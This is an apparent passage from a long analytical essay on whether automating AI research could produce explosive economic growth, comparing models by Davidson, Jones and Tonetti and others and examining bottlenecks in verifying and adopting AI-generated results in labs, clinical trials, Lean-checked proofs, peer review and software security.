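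Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put r between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year. If r is 1.2, each doubling raises the growth rate by 12%, so the doublings come closer together and efficiency becomes infinite after about nine years. If r is 1.9, each doubling raises the growth rate by 39%, and this happens after three and a half years. If r is 0.9, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 7%, and there is no explosion. Nothing real becomes infinite, so in the first two cases some limit outside the model has to stop the process.

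These estimates are very uncertain. Three subfields are a small sample, and the spread between them doesn't show how uncertain each estimate is. Research effort is also hard to measure, and a 20% error, which would matter little in most economic estimates, could move r from 1.2 to below 1. Even if r is above 1 today, it might not stay there if researchers find the easy improvements first.

The estimates are still harder to interpret because researchers in these fields also had increasing computing power for their experiments. Some of the progress credited to their effort may have come from the added computing power. If half of the progress did, the r that applies to research effort alone is 0.6 to 0.95, and improvements in software could not sustain explosive growth on a fixed stock of computers. Whether thinking can replace experiments therefore matters as much as r, and existing estimates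 of how easily it can do so differ sharply.

### Loops that run through several sectors

Explosive growth doesn't have to come from software alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with two feedback loops. The technological loop arises because research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive, and the economic loop because higher output finances more research. In the model, the growth rate keeps rising if the two loops together are stronger than diminishing returns.

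A stripped-down version with only two research sectors, software and chips, shows how the loops add up. AI does all the software research and accounts for a share a of the costs of chip research. Better software and better chips both increase the amount of research that AI can do. A 1% increase in AI work raises national output by e percent, and a constant share of output pays for computers. Growth then explodes if this number exceeds 1:

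loop strength = (r for software + a × r for chips) ÷ (1 − e)

Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 5 for chips, since transistor counts grew by 35% a year while research effort grew by 6.8%. Suppose that r for software is only 0.7, so the software loop alone would fade. If AI accounts for 5% of chip research, chips add 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, and the total is 0.95. If e is 0.1, dividing by 0.9 raises the total to 1.06, and growth explodes, though very slowly at first. Neither the 5% nor the 0.1 looks like a radical assumption, so a low r for software doesn't by itself rule out explosive growth.

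Davidson and colleagues also run a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years. They call the simulation simple, and the timing deserves much less confidence than the finding that sectors can reinforce each other.

Bottlenecks weaken these loops gradually. If the elasticity of substitution in chip research is one half and AI becomes ten times cheaper, AI's share of chip research costs falls from 5% to 1.6%. Chips then add 0.08 to the loop strength instead of 0.25. To keep the loop as strong, AI would have to take over new tasks in chip research while getting better at the old ones. According to Davidson and colleagues, bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI automates tasks fast enough. That condition is hard to meet because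 the last tasks to automate are probably the hardest.

Neither of the two loops, as described, includes a step for absorption. In them, a new idea in one sector raises the productivity of research elsewhere, and output rises as a result. This may be close to the truth for software, but it is much less so for hardware, where a battery coating discovered at the start of the simulation could still have no factory to produce it at the end.

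### How much past growth came from automation

In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) expect the same kind of loop but much slower growth. They revised their numbers repeatedly before the National Bureau of Economic Research published the paper in November 2026, so it helps to know which draft a figure comes from.

In their model, people and machines can both do any task, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Tasks are weak links, with σ below 1. When a firm hands a task to a machine, it gains nothing at that moment, because it switches exactly when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps getting better at the task and a person would not have. The accounting equation reflects this:

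TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (growth of machine productivity − growth of human productivity)

Both productivities are for single tasks. Baseline growth covers people getting better at their tasks and every other source of TFP growth, such as better products.

The March draft applies the equation to American private business from 1950 to 2023. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and capital received 35% of income on average, so this difference accounts for about 1.3 points of annual growth. Adding baseline growth of at most −0.1% gives the observed TFP growth of 1.2%.

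Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same rate but firms had given them no new tasks after 1950. Machine work would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%. Faster machines would then have added almost nothing, and the economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth. Agriculture, where machines already did nearly half of the tasks in 1950, would have lost 28%.

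This is striking evidence that growth depended on spreading machines to more tasks, but it rests on an unusual measurement. To estimate the share of tasks that machines performed, the paper used ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one in different years, a step it calls "heroic". ChatGPT's answers imply that machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means that each year machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. If the true rate was half of that, the lower bound on the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the data no longer show that automation mattered much.

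The 87% also depends on σ, which the March draft sets to 0.3. With a σ of 0.1 the loss is 57%, and with 0.5 it is 134%, so TFP would have fallen. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti concluded that essentially all TFP growth would have disappeared. They warned that the numbers would change, mainly because of the ChatGPT estimates, and the qualitative result has been more stable than any single figure.

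Their case for a low σ rests on two kinds of data. The first is estimates of how easily capital and labour replace each other. One review of many such studies argues for a mean of 0.3, while more recent work finds 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates are upper limits on σ because they include firms' freedom to give tasks to machines. The second is the share of national income that goes to computers. It fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% despite enormous growth in computing power, which should have raised the share if σ were above 1.

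### What infinitely good machines would add today

The same assumptions imply very small gains if AI can automate only part of the economy. Software accounts for about 2% of American output. Making it infinitely productive would raise output by 2% if σ is one half, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3.

Automating all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of output, would raise output by just under a fifth at a σ of 0.3. The gain is this small partly because the calculation assumes that the cognitive workers stay idle. If they moved to physical work and were as good at it as the people already there, the number of workers on those tasks would double and output would rise by nearly half. Retraining so many people would take time, so the smaller figure is probably closer to the short-run effect. In either case, the gain is a one-time increase in output. Growth would be explosive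 only if machines kept taking over more tasks.

### Two simulations of continued automation

Their forward-looking model lets this happen. Output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. The exponents in the ideas production function come from Bloom and colleagues and correspond to an r of one third. Ideas therefore get harder to find much faster than in AI software, and research alone could not sustain an explosion. Automation strengthens the loop. When no task stays human forever but the last few take endlessly long to automate, the strength of the loop is:

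F = r × [L + M × s ÷ (1 − s)]

A 1% increase in ideas raises people's productivity at their tasks by L% and machines' productivity at theirs by M%. Capital's share of income, s, settles at about 36%. Dividing by 1 − s allows for the extra capital that higher output pays for.

The slow calibration treats AI as a continuation of the past. L is 0.5, M is 4.13, and F is about 0.95, just too low for explosive growth. The fast calibration assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they did in the American computer industry. This raises M to 9.96 and F to about 2, and growth becomes explosive.

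Even in the slow calibration, growth accelerates. With the population growing at 1% a year, long-run economic growth is F/(1 − F) times 1%, or 19% a year. But the economy approaches that rate so slowly that growth is only 2.5% in 2075, and average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be at constant growth.

In the fast calibration, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks always do, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at those tasks. In the slow calibration, whether some tasks always need people hardly affects growth for 75 years, so nobody could use growth figures from the next few decades to tell which assumption is right.

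Later figures show somewhat faster growth. In slides from May 2026, Charles Jones shows growth of up to 13% in the fast calibration. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) places this growth rate in 2040 and gives σ as 0.2 in the draft that was current in July 2026. A lower σ should slow growth, so changes to other inputs must have more than offset it.

Charles Jones thinks the future will probably lie between rapid acceleration and business as usual. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), the Chinese translation of a journal article, he writes that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually removes almost all weak links. According to the author note, he finished the article before going on leave from Stanford in June 2026 to work for Anthropic.

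The table compares the simulations, using the March figures for Jones and Tonetti.

| | Davidson and colleagues | Jones and Tonetti, slow | Jones and Tonetti, fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | Bottlenecks allowed, but fast automation can overcome them | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Speed of automation | Software research fully automated from the start | 1.7% of remaining human tasks a year at first, then faster | About 4% a year at first, then faster |
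| What AI and other machines take over | All software research and 5% of other sectors | A growing share of production and research | A growing share of production and research |
| Absorption | No separate step | Immediate once machines are cheaper | Immediate once machines are cheaper |
| Result | Singularity within six years | 2.5% growth in 2075 | Nearly 10% growth in 2040, singularity before 2060 unless some tasks stay human |

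### Whether past automation is a guide to AI

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly dispute how fast they assume automation will proceed. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, so they would show little of this change. The post predicts that robots will match people at general physical work around 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. Once machines can do all the essential human work, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between human and machine tasks no longer matters much, and other limits, such as energy, would constrain growth instead.

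The blogger agrees that this disagreement is about inputs rather than the model, and that the same equations should produce the faster forecast if automation is faster. The weak point is the step from cognitive to physical tasks. Much of the evidence for rapid progress comes from the length of the computer tasks that AI can complete, and success at those may not carry over to robots. The post itself describes ordinary hardware engineering as the main constraint on robotics. To show how long such work can take, Charles Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which competed in a desert race held by DARPA, the American defence research agency, more than 20 years ago, in 2005.

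*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) makes more technical objections, which concern the January draft but mostly apply to the March one too. Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, so an improvement in AI counts the same as an improvement in tractors and can't feed back into AI research in particular. That feedback is the main thing Davidson and colleagues add. The single stock also improves machines at all tasks by the same proportion, but firms would have a strong incentive to aim their research at whatever task was holding them back.

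Firms have always had that incentive, because they gain most by automating the expensive tasks that remain, and the historical rate of automation already includes the results of their efforts. For growth to be faster than forecast, AI would have to make research on bottlenecks easier to direct than it used to be. AI might do this by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better hypotheses, as the same essay suggests. That would change the exponents that Jones and Tonetti hold constant.

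The essay also proposes adding digital workers to the model, with their number growing with investment in AI. In the existing model, an AI agent already counts as capital that does a human task, so the change would matter only if firms could add agents much faster than other kinds of capital. They probably could for work done on a computer, but a kindergarten or a building site would gain less.

Slow automation doesn't necessarily mean slow growth either. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines learn new tasks from the data it produces. The share of tasks left to people declines ever more gradually, even when it eventually goes to zero. Growth still becomes explosive once capital can accumulate, though wages stagnate in the long run. The result is theoretical and gives no dates, but it shows that inferring growth from the pace of automation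 also requires an assumption about capital.

### Whether capital could keep up

One objection to explosive models is that they make accumulation too easy. Output has to become chips, power stations and factories before it can run more AI, but many models treat this conversion as immediate. The model of Jones and Tonetti does too, which makes its forecast of slow growth more impressive but makes it a weaker model of fast growth.

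With their parameters, the economy starts with capital worth two and a half years of output, invests 20% of output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. Capital therefore grows by 0.20/2.5 − 0.05 = 3% a year. For capital to grow by 30% a year while the ratio of capital to output stays the same, the economy would have to invest 2.5 × (0.30 + 0.05), or almost 90% of its output.

Explosive growth requires each dollar of capital to produce far more than it does now. Jones and Tonetti derive this increase from rising machine productivity, and Davidson and colleagues derive it from spillovers between research sectors. Assuming such an increase is reasonable for computer chips, which have improved rapidly for decades, but there is much less evidence for it in power lines and buildings. Robots that build factories could help with both, but firms would first have to build the robots and get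 them working.

Moll and Imas object more broadly to inferring explosive economic growth from explosive growth in AI capabilities. They accept that capabilities are already growing explosively, but consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They expect AI to affect the economy with "long and variable lags", a phrase they adapt from Milton Friedman on monetary policy. They note that even Anthropic's economic model produces double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario.

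The objection does not rule out explosive growth after the lags. A 20-year lag would defeat a forecast for 2035, but Moll and Imas explicitly leave 2080 and 2100 aside. Supporters of the explosive case can also reply that past lags were long because people had to learn and reorganise, and that AI might speed up both. They would need evidence for this, since AI that is good at research may not be good at changing how a firm works.

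### What separates the two forecasts

*Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, 2026) reports that technologists and economists stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground. The writer suspects that their starting beliefs differ more than their beliefs about AI. Both groups can at least use their models to identify which beliefs are worth arguing about.

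Jones and Tonetti provide a shortcut for this. The strength of their loop is approximately:

F = [0.5% + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)] ÷ initial economic growth

The automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over in a year. Initial growth is 3%. The table extends the formula to an automation rate of 10%, far above anything in the data. Growth explodes when F is above 1.

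| σ | Automation rate 1.7% | 4% | 10% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 6.8 |

At the historical rate of automation, the choice of σ determines whether the loop's strength is above or below 1. At 4% or more, the loop is strong enough for an explosion at any of these values of σ, which then mainly affects how long the explosion takes. Raising the automation rate from 1.7% to 10% matters much more than raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5. The higher automation rate also shortens the time machines need to take over half of the remaining human tasks from 41 years to seven.

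So most of the gap comes from how fast automation spreads beyond software. Davidson and colleagues also let AI research speed up further AI research, which accounts for much of the rest because part of the economy can then have an r above 1 while the whole has an r of one third. Both are claims about AI that evidence could settle within a few years. Bottlenecks matter mostly through these two claims, since even a low σ can't stop growth for long if people are no longer needed for any essential task.

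The historical rate of 1.7% describes technology in use, including past delays in absorbing it, because Jones and Tonetti told ChatGPT to consider how many farms had automated a task. In their model, firms switch to a machine as soon as it is cheaper, so the delays come from the cost of machines. If the delays actually came from firms being slow to learn about good machines or to reorganise around them, better AI research would speed up automation by less than the model implies. If AI made the learning and reorganising easier, automation could speed up by more.

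The two absorption equations show how much absorption could matter to an explosive loop. Suppose a research loop has an r of 1.5, the frontier initially grows at 50% a year, and firms already use all of it. If firms adopt every improvement at once, technology becomes infinite after six years. The result changes if research depends on the technology in use and absorption is slow. If absorption is a delay and firms adopt 10% of the unused technology each year, the explosion still happens, but after about 26 years. If absorption is a ceiling and technology in use can't grow by more than 10% a year, the explosion never happens. Frontier growth slows to 1.5 × 10% = 15% a year, and technology in use grows at 10%.

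A ceiling of 30% a year on growth would still allow ten times today's rate, so a limit on absorption can rule out a singularity without ruling out explosive growth in the weaker sense.

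## Checking and testing AI-generated results

Before firms can use a new result, somebody has to check whether it is true, and the time and money this takes vary enormously between fields. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik 2026) points out that a computer can often verify a candidate solution in mathematics immediately and at almost no cost, while each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. If ideas became easy to generate in every field at the same time, untested ones would pile up first in the laboratory sciences.

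### Hypotheses waiting for a laboratory

The most direct evidence of such a pile comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech research group. It combines 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of 2,690 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain.

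The researchers said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But 44% said that their main bottleneck had shifted over the previous two years towards later steps such as physical experiments, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with one of the study's leaders, adds that nearly a quarter of respondents named experiments or data collection as their main constraint, and that the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

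The evidence for the backlog comes only from the survey, so the 15 million interactions don't strengthen it. Researchers reported the backlog themselves, and nobody counted their hypotheses before and after they began using AI. Two of the three organisations behind the study belong to a company that sells AI, although a growing backlog isn't an obviously flattering result for them. The team recruited respondents through online panels, which Hall says in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* may have drawn in too many frequent AI users.

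It is also unclear how much a backlog of hypotheses matters. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) acknowledges that most scientists had plenty of ideas before AI, and a laboratory that tests as many hypotheses as before loses nothing by having a longer list of untested ones. The survey is therefore decent evidence that testing hasn't kept pace with ideas, but it doesn't show how many discoveries the shortage of testing is preventing.

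That depends on the quality of the ideas, which the study did not measure. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 hypotheses a year, and its test confirms 80% of the true ones but also 5% of the false ones. If 20 of the 100 are true, it gets 16 correct confirmations and 4 false ones. If an influx of easily generated ideas lowers the number of true hypotheses to 5, it gets 4 correct confirmations and about 5 false ones, so more than half of its confirmations are wrong. If AI instead helps choose the hypotheses, so that 40 are true, the laboratory gets 3 false confirmations and 32 correct ones, eight times as many correct ones as in the previous case from the same number of experiments.

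A few cases suggest that AI can help researchers choose what to investigate. Google DeepMind describes a search by Gary Peltz of Stanford University for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz picked two candidates, and the company's Co-Scientist system picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's did. In another case, Co-Scientist took two days to produce, as its top-ranked hypothesis, the explanation of antibiotic resistance that José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade establishing. Having it earlier might have saved them years of work on wrong ideas, though they would still have needed the experiments that confirmed it. The company that built the system chose these success stories, and five drugs are too few to compare Peltz's judgement with Co-Scientist's. Another reason for caution is that about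 half of the survey's respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

Checking also takes up some of the time that AI saves. Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 89% of the researchers who save time spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Somebody who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking still gains more than five. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), a group of OpenAI staff and academics, looked at over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. Both studies mostly cover desk work. Testing a predicted protein function in a living system requires an experiment, which can take far longer than the prediction.

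Automated laboratories could make more experiments possible. According to Google DeepMind, the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of them. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that the experiments they can handle are still fairly limited, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. The laboratories are also expensive. More money and better robots should ease these limits on throughput.

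The delay is harder to reduce because cells need time to grow and reactions need time to finish. A researcher who needs ten six-week experiments in a row, each designed from the last result, will need more than a year no matter how many robots the laboratory has. The laboratory could save time by running several possible next steps at once, but most of them would be wasted.

### Trials in people

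Drug development most clearly shows the difference between finding a candidate and testing it. AI can propose molecules, predict how they bind to a target and rank them for synthesis, all before the first clinical trial. Phase I trials mainly test safety in a small group, Phase II trials test for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in many more patients.

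The trade association BIO and its partners, in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), calculated how long each stage took and how many drugs passed it. The last column follows 100 drugs that enter Phase I.

| Stage | Average duration | Share that pass | Drugs left out of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52% | 52 |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 29% | 15 |
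| Phase III | 3.3 years | 58% | 9 |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% | 8 |

A successful drug took about ten and a half years to get from its first trial to approval. If AI shortened the design work from four years to one, patients would get the drug three years sooner, but trials and approval would still take about ten and a half years. As long as trials had room for every candidate, this wait would delay drugs without reducing how many were approved each year.

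Clinical trials have limited room for more candidates because they need patients, clinics and money. Suppose a Phase III trial needs 1,000 patients, clinics can enrol 50 suitable ones a month, and doctors have to follow each patient for a year. Enrolment takes 20 months and the whole trial takes 32. If ten companies test rival drugs for the same disease and share the patients equally, each trial enrols five a month and takes nearly 18 years. The year of follow-up is a fixed delay, but enrolment is limited by throughput, so it grows from 20 months to 200 when ten trials share the same supply of patients. In practice, companies would abandon most of the ten or recruit in more countries, so better ways of choosing among candidates would help a great deal.

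AI may also raise the share of drugs that pass clinical trials. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase I, well above the usual rate, and about 40% had passed Phase II. The Phase II figure is based on a handful of trials, so it may not differ from the usual rate. If 85% of drugs passed Phase I, 40% of those passed Phase II, and success rates in later stages didn't change, 100 drugs would lead to about 18 approvals instead of 8.

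But with better candidates, 34 drugs would reach Phase III, the most expensive stage, instead of 15. If there were money and patients for only 15 of those trials, the queue would move from Phase II to Phase III, and approvals would stay at about 8 unless companies could tell which 15 drugs were the most promising.

AI could in principle shorten trials too, by finding suitable patients faster or predicting outcomes from early measurements. Codreanu told Gamble that clinical testing and expert judgement would still be necessary in the short and medium term, even with very good models. A prediction can replace a trial only after enough earlier trials have shown that this kind of prediction is reliable.

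### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians used to check a new proof by reading it, which could take experts months if the proof was long. A computer can check a proof written in the programming language Lean, because every step has to follow fixed rules. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct. Until recently, translating a major proof into Lean was a big project. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) recalls in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* that several famous translations, including one led by Terence Tao, needed teams of volunteers.

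AI systems can now write the Lean version as well as the proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that resolved 372 open problems in mathematics. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved about 9%. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) wrote that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

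Only some of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs. One without a Lean proof showed that randomness gives no extra power to programs with very little memory. Fortnow (2026) wrote *Complexity and Lean* to explain why such results are hard to translate into Lean. Human readers assume that a program made of a few simple operations runs quickly, but proving this in Lean takes a lot of work. By the time he published the post, nine days after the release, OpenAI had posted a Lean proof, and he suggested that readers might ignore the whole post.

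Checking a proof by computer can still delay results. When Tristan Buckmaster announced results on the equations of fluid flow in September, he held one back because its Lean verification was unfinished. But a wait for a computer is easier to shorten than a wait for one of the few people who can follow the argument, because adding computers is much simpler than training experts.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that people still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it requires care with every definition the statement uses.

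Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. Fortnow recalls in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that as a graduate student he worked through a difficult manuscript until he had verified every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. Readers complained that the October papers were badly written, and OpenAI itself now describes its manuscripts as "raw research data". Thang Luong, who leads work on an AI system for mathematics at Google DeepMind, expects "proof indigestion", with breakthroughs arriving faster than people can review them. OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to study the three discoveries it announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

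One of the three refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. With n variables, there are 2^n choices. The hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's model found a method that takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps for every c above zero, once n is large enough.

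OpenAI announced the result on 26 October 2026 with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. Two days later, Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, recommended a simpler account by Ryan O'Donnell, and Shiva Kintali had posted another. Similarly, in early November the start-up Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, and obtained a Lean certificate. Scott Aaronson reported that month, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

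So the delay between a machine's proof and human understanding can be very short. But both problems were famous, and experts dropped other work to study them. The less celebrated of the 372 October results need time from the same readers, and a delay of a few days for the most interesting result is weak evidence of how many results a field can absorb in a year.

Even a correct result may have little practical use. The new 3-SAT method takes roughly 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps for a formula with n variables, where the O stands for an unspecified constant. If that constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, a formula with a million variables would need about 2^(0.97n) steps, hardly better than trying every choice. Engineers already solve many large practical formulas with conflict-driven clause learning, and Fortnow (2026) predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that no version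 of the new method will ever beat it. The method also offers no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

The refutation has also created work. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems have no fast solution. Those conclusions may still be true, but they have lost their support, so researchers have to look for new arguments or new algorithms. A correct proof that is checked by machine and understood within days can therefore create more new research work than usable technology.

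### Reviewing papers with AI

Most research papers can't be checked in Lean, so editors rely on volunteers to read them. AI adds to this work because it makes papers and grant applications easier to write. Google DeepMind notes that good writing used to help reviewers pick out careful work and no longer does.

AI can do some of the reading. In October 2026, Google released Deep Review, a tool that looks for mathematical errors, logical gaps and unsupported claims in manuscripts. *No. 030* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, summarises the evidence from an earlier version. Google piloted that version on more than 15,000 conference submissions. On a small benchmark of 26 papers with 29 known errors in their proofs, it found 26 of the errors, while a single request to Gemini found 16. Users also reported that it sometimes challenged correct proofs.

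With so few errors in the benchmark, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. The false alarm rate matters just as much. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error, and the tool flags 90 of them along with a tenth of the 900 sound papers. Editors then have 180 papers to examine instead of 1,000, but half of the flags are wrong and the tool misses ten flawed papers. If the tool flagged half of the sound papers, editors would have 540 to examine and might soon stop paying attention to the flags.

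No such tool can tell whether an experiment described in a paper took place. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at MIT, reported that an AI tool had greatly increased the number of materials, patents and prototypes at a large company. It attracted wide attention because it seemed to follow AI-assisted findings through to products. Its argument persuaded prominent economists, but readers had no way to inspect the data. In May 2025, MIT disavowed the paper, saying it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data. The paper therefore can't serve as evidence on either side of the question.

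*How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) discusses a proposal by a group of theoretical computer scientists for hiring in their field. Departments would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and would test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. Experts can judge only so many papers, and the limit would also remove a reason to produce more. Fortnow suggests that an AI system could read applications more thoroughly than professors do, but suspects that departments would feel uneasy about handing over the job.

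### Using results without checking them

Many firms can use a result that nobody has checked instead of letting it wait. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model this choice by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying that the machine did it properly. Computing power and accumulated knowledge quickly lower the cost of automation, but the cost of verification falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. As a result, the range of tasks that machines can do cheaply grows faster than the range that people can afford to check.

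Comparing the two costs gives four kinds of work:

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Catalini and colleagues think this explains why the first AI products to spread widely were chatbots, images and short pieces of code, which a user can judge in seconds. They expect longer and more consequential tasks to fall into the Runaway Risk Zone, where firms gain by deploying work that nobody has verified.

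A firm may skip a check that would benefit society because much of the damage it would prevent falls on others, which economists call an externality. Suppose an AI-generated change to a production process has a 5% chance of being harmful, and checking it costs $20,000. If the change is harmful, it does $1 million of damage, but the firm bears only $100,000 and its customers and neighbours bear the rest. Checking would save the firm an expected $5,000, so it skips the check, even though checking would save society as a whole an expected $50,000. With ten such unchecked changes a year, the expected damage is $500,000, and with a thousand it is $50 million, although the risk from each change is the same.

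Firms are more tempted to skip the check when they have to queue for it. If the change would earn the firm $10,000 a month and the specialists who could check it are busy for six months, waiting costs $60,000 on top of the fee. Even a firm liable for all of the damage would then do better not to wait. The queue stops growing because some of the work leaves it unchecked.

A bottleneck in checking is harder to detect if firms can skip the checks, because waits may stay short and productivity may rise until the failures appear. Catalini and colleagues call the extreme case a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output is high but much of it doesn't do what people wanted.

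Their model is theoretical, and its central assumption is that verification stays tied to human time. Mathematics is a clear exception, because AI and Lean have reduced the work needed for both verification and discovery. They warn against using one AI system to check another, because both may miss the same errors. Lean largely avoids that problem because it applies fixed rules instead of judging whether an argument looks convincing. Deep Review is more exposed, because a language model reviewing papers may overlook the kinds of mistakes language models make when writing them. How far the model applies to other fields depends on how many of them can develop independent checks that take little work.

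The supply of human checkers could also shrink. People learn to judge results by first doing routine work, so firms that automate that work train fewer people who can do this. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Cohen and Levinthal reasoned similarly that firms learn to use outside research by doing their own. A firm that cuts its junior staff saves money immediately, but may not discover for years that it has nobody able to check its AI systems' results.

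Whether unchecked results wait or go into use depends largely on who is allowed to skip the check. A drug company can't sell a medicine without trials, so a shortage of testing causes delays. A firm that changes its own software or pricing usually needs nobody's permission, so it can go ahead without testing and risk causing damage. Stricter liability would make firms that can skip the check pay for more of the damage they cause. In the example above, a firm liable for the full $1 million would pay for the check if it could be done immediately, but would still take the risk if the wait were six months. Liability would therefore work much better if more people or tools were also available to do the checking.

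## Putting results to use in firms

A result can pass every check and still have no effect until somebody acts on it. This step is unusually easy to see in software security, because AI finds many security flaws, a serious flaw clearly needs repair, and public records show many of the repairs. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers thinks the use of AI to search for flaws is the main reason for the increase.

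### Repairs to open-source software

Since April 2026, Anthropic has run Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to look for flaws in important software. Much of this software is open source, meaning that anyone can read and change the code, and volunteers often maintain it. The table shows the counts from Anthropic's dashboard for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---:|
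| Candidate flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The longest queue is for review. The outside firms reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report, and they had reviewed about a sixth of the candidates. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), human capacity to validate the findings is the bottleneck. Some flaws also wait after review, because Anthropic and its partners can't report every flaw they have confirmed.

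Anthropic has shortened this queue partly by sending findings straight to maintainers, who then have to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads work on curl, a widely used data transfer tool, received 45 reports. By early November he had assessed 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because curl is only one project and the firms concentrate on findings that look serious. But many of the 3,225 unreviewed reports may describe no real flaw, and ignoring those does no harm.

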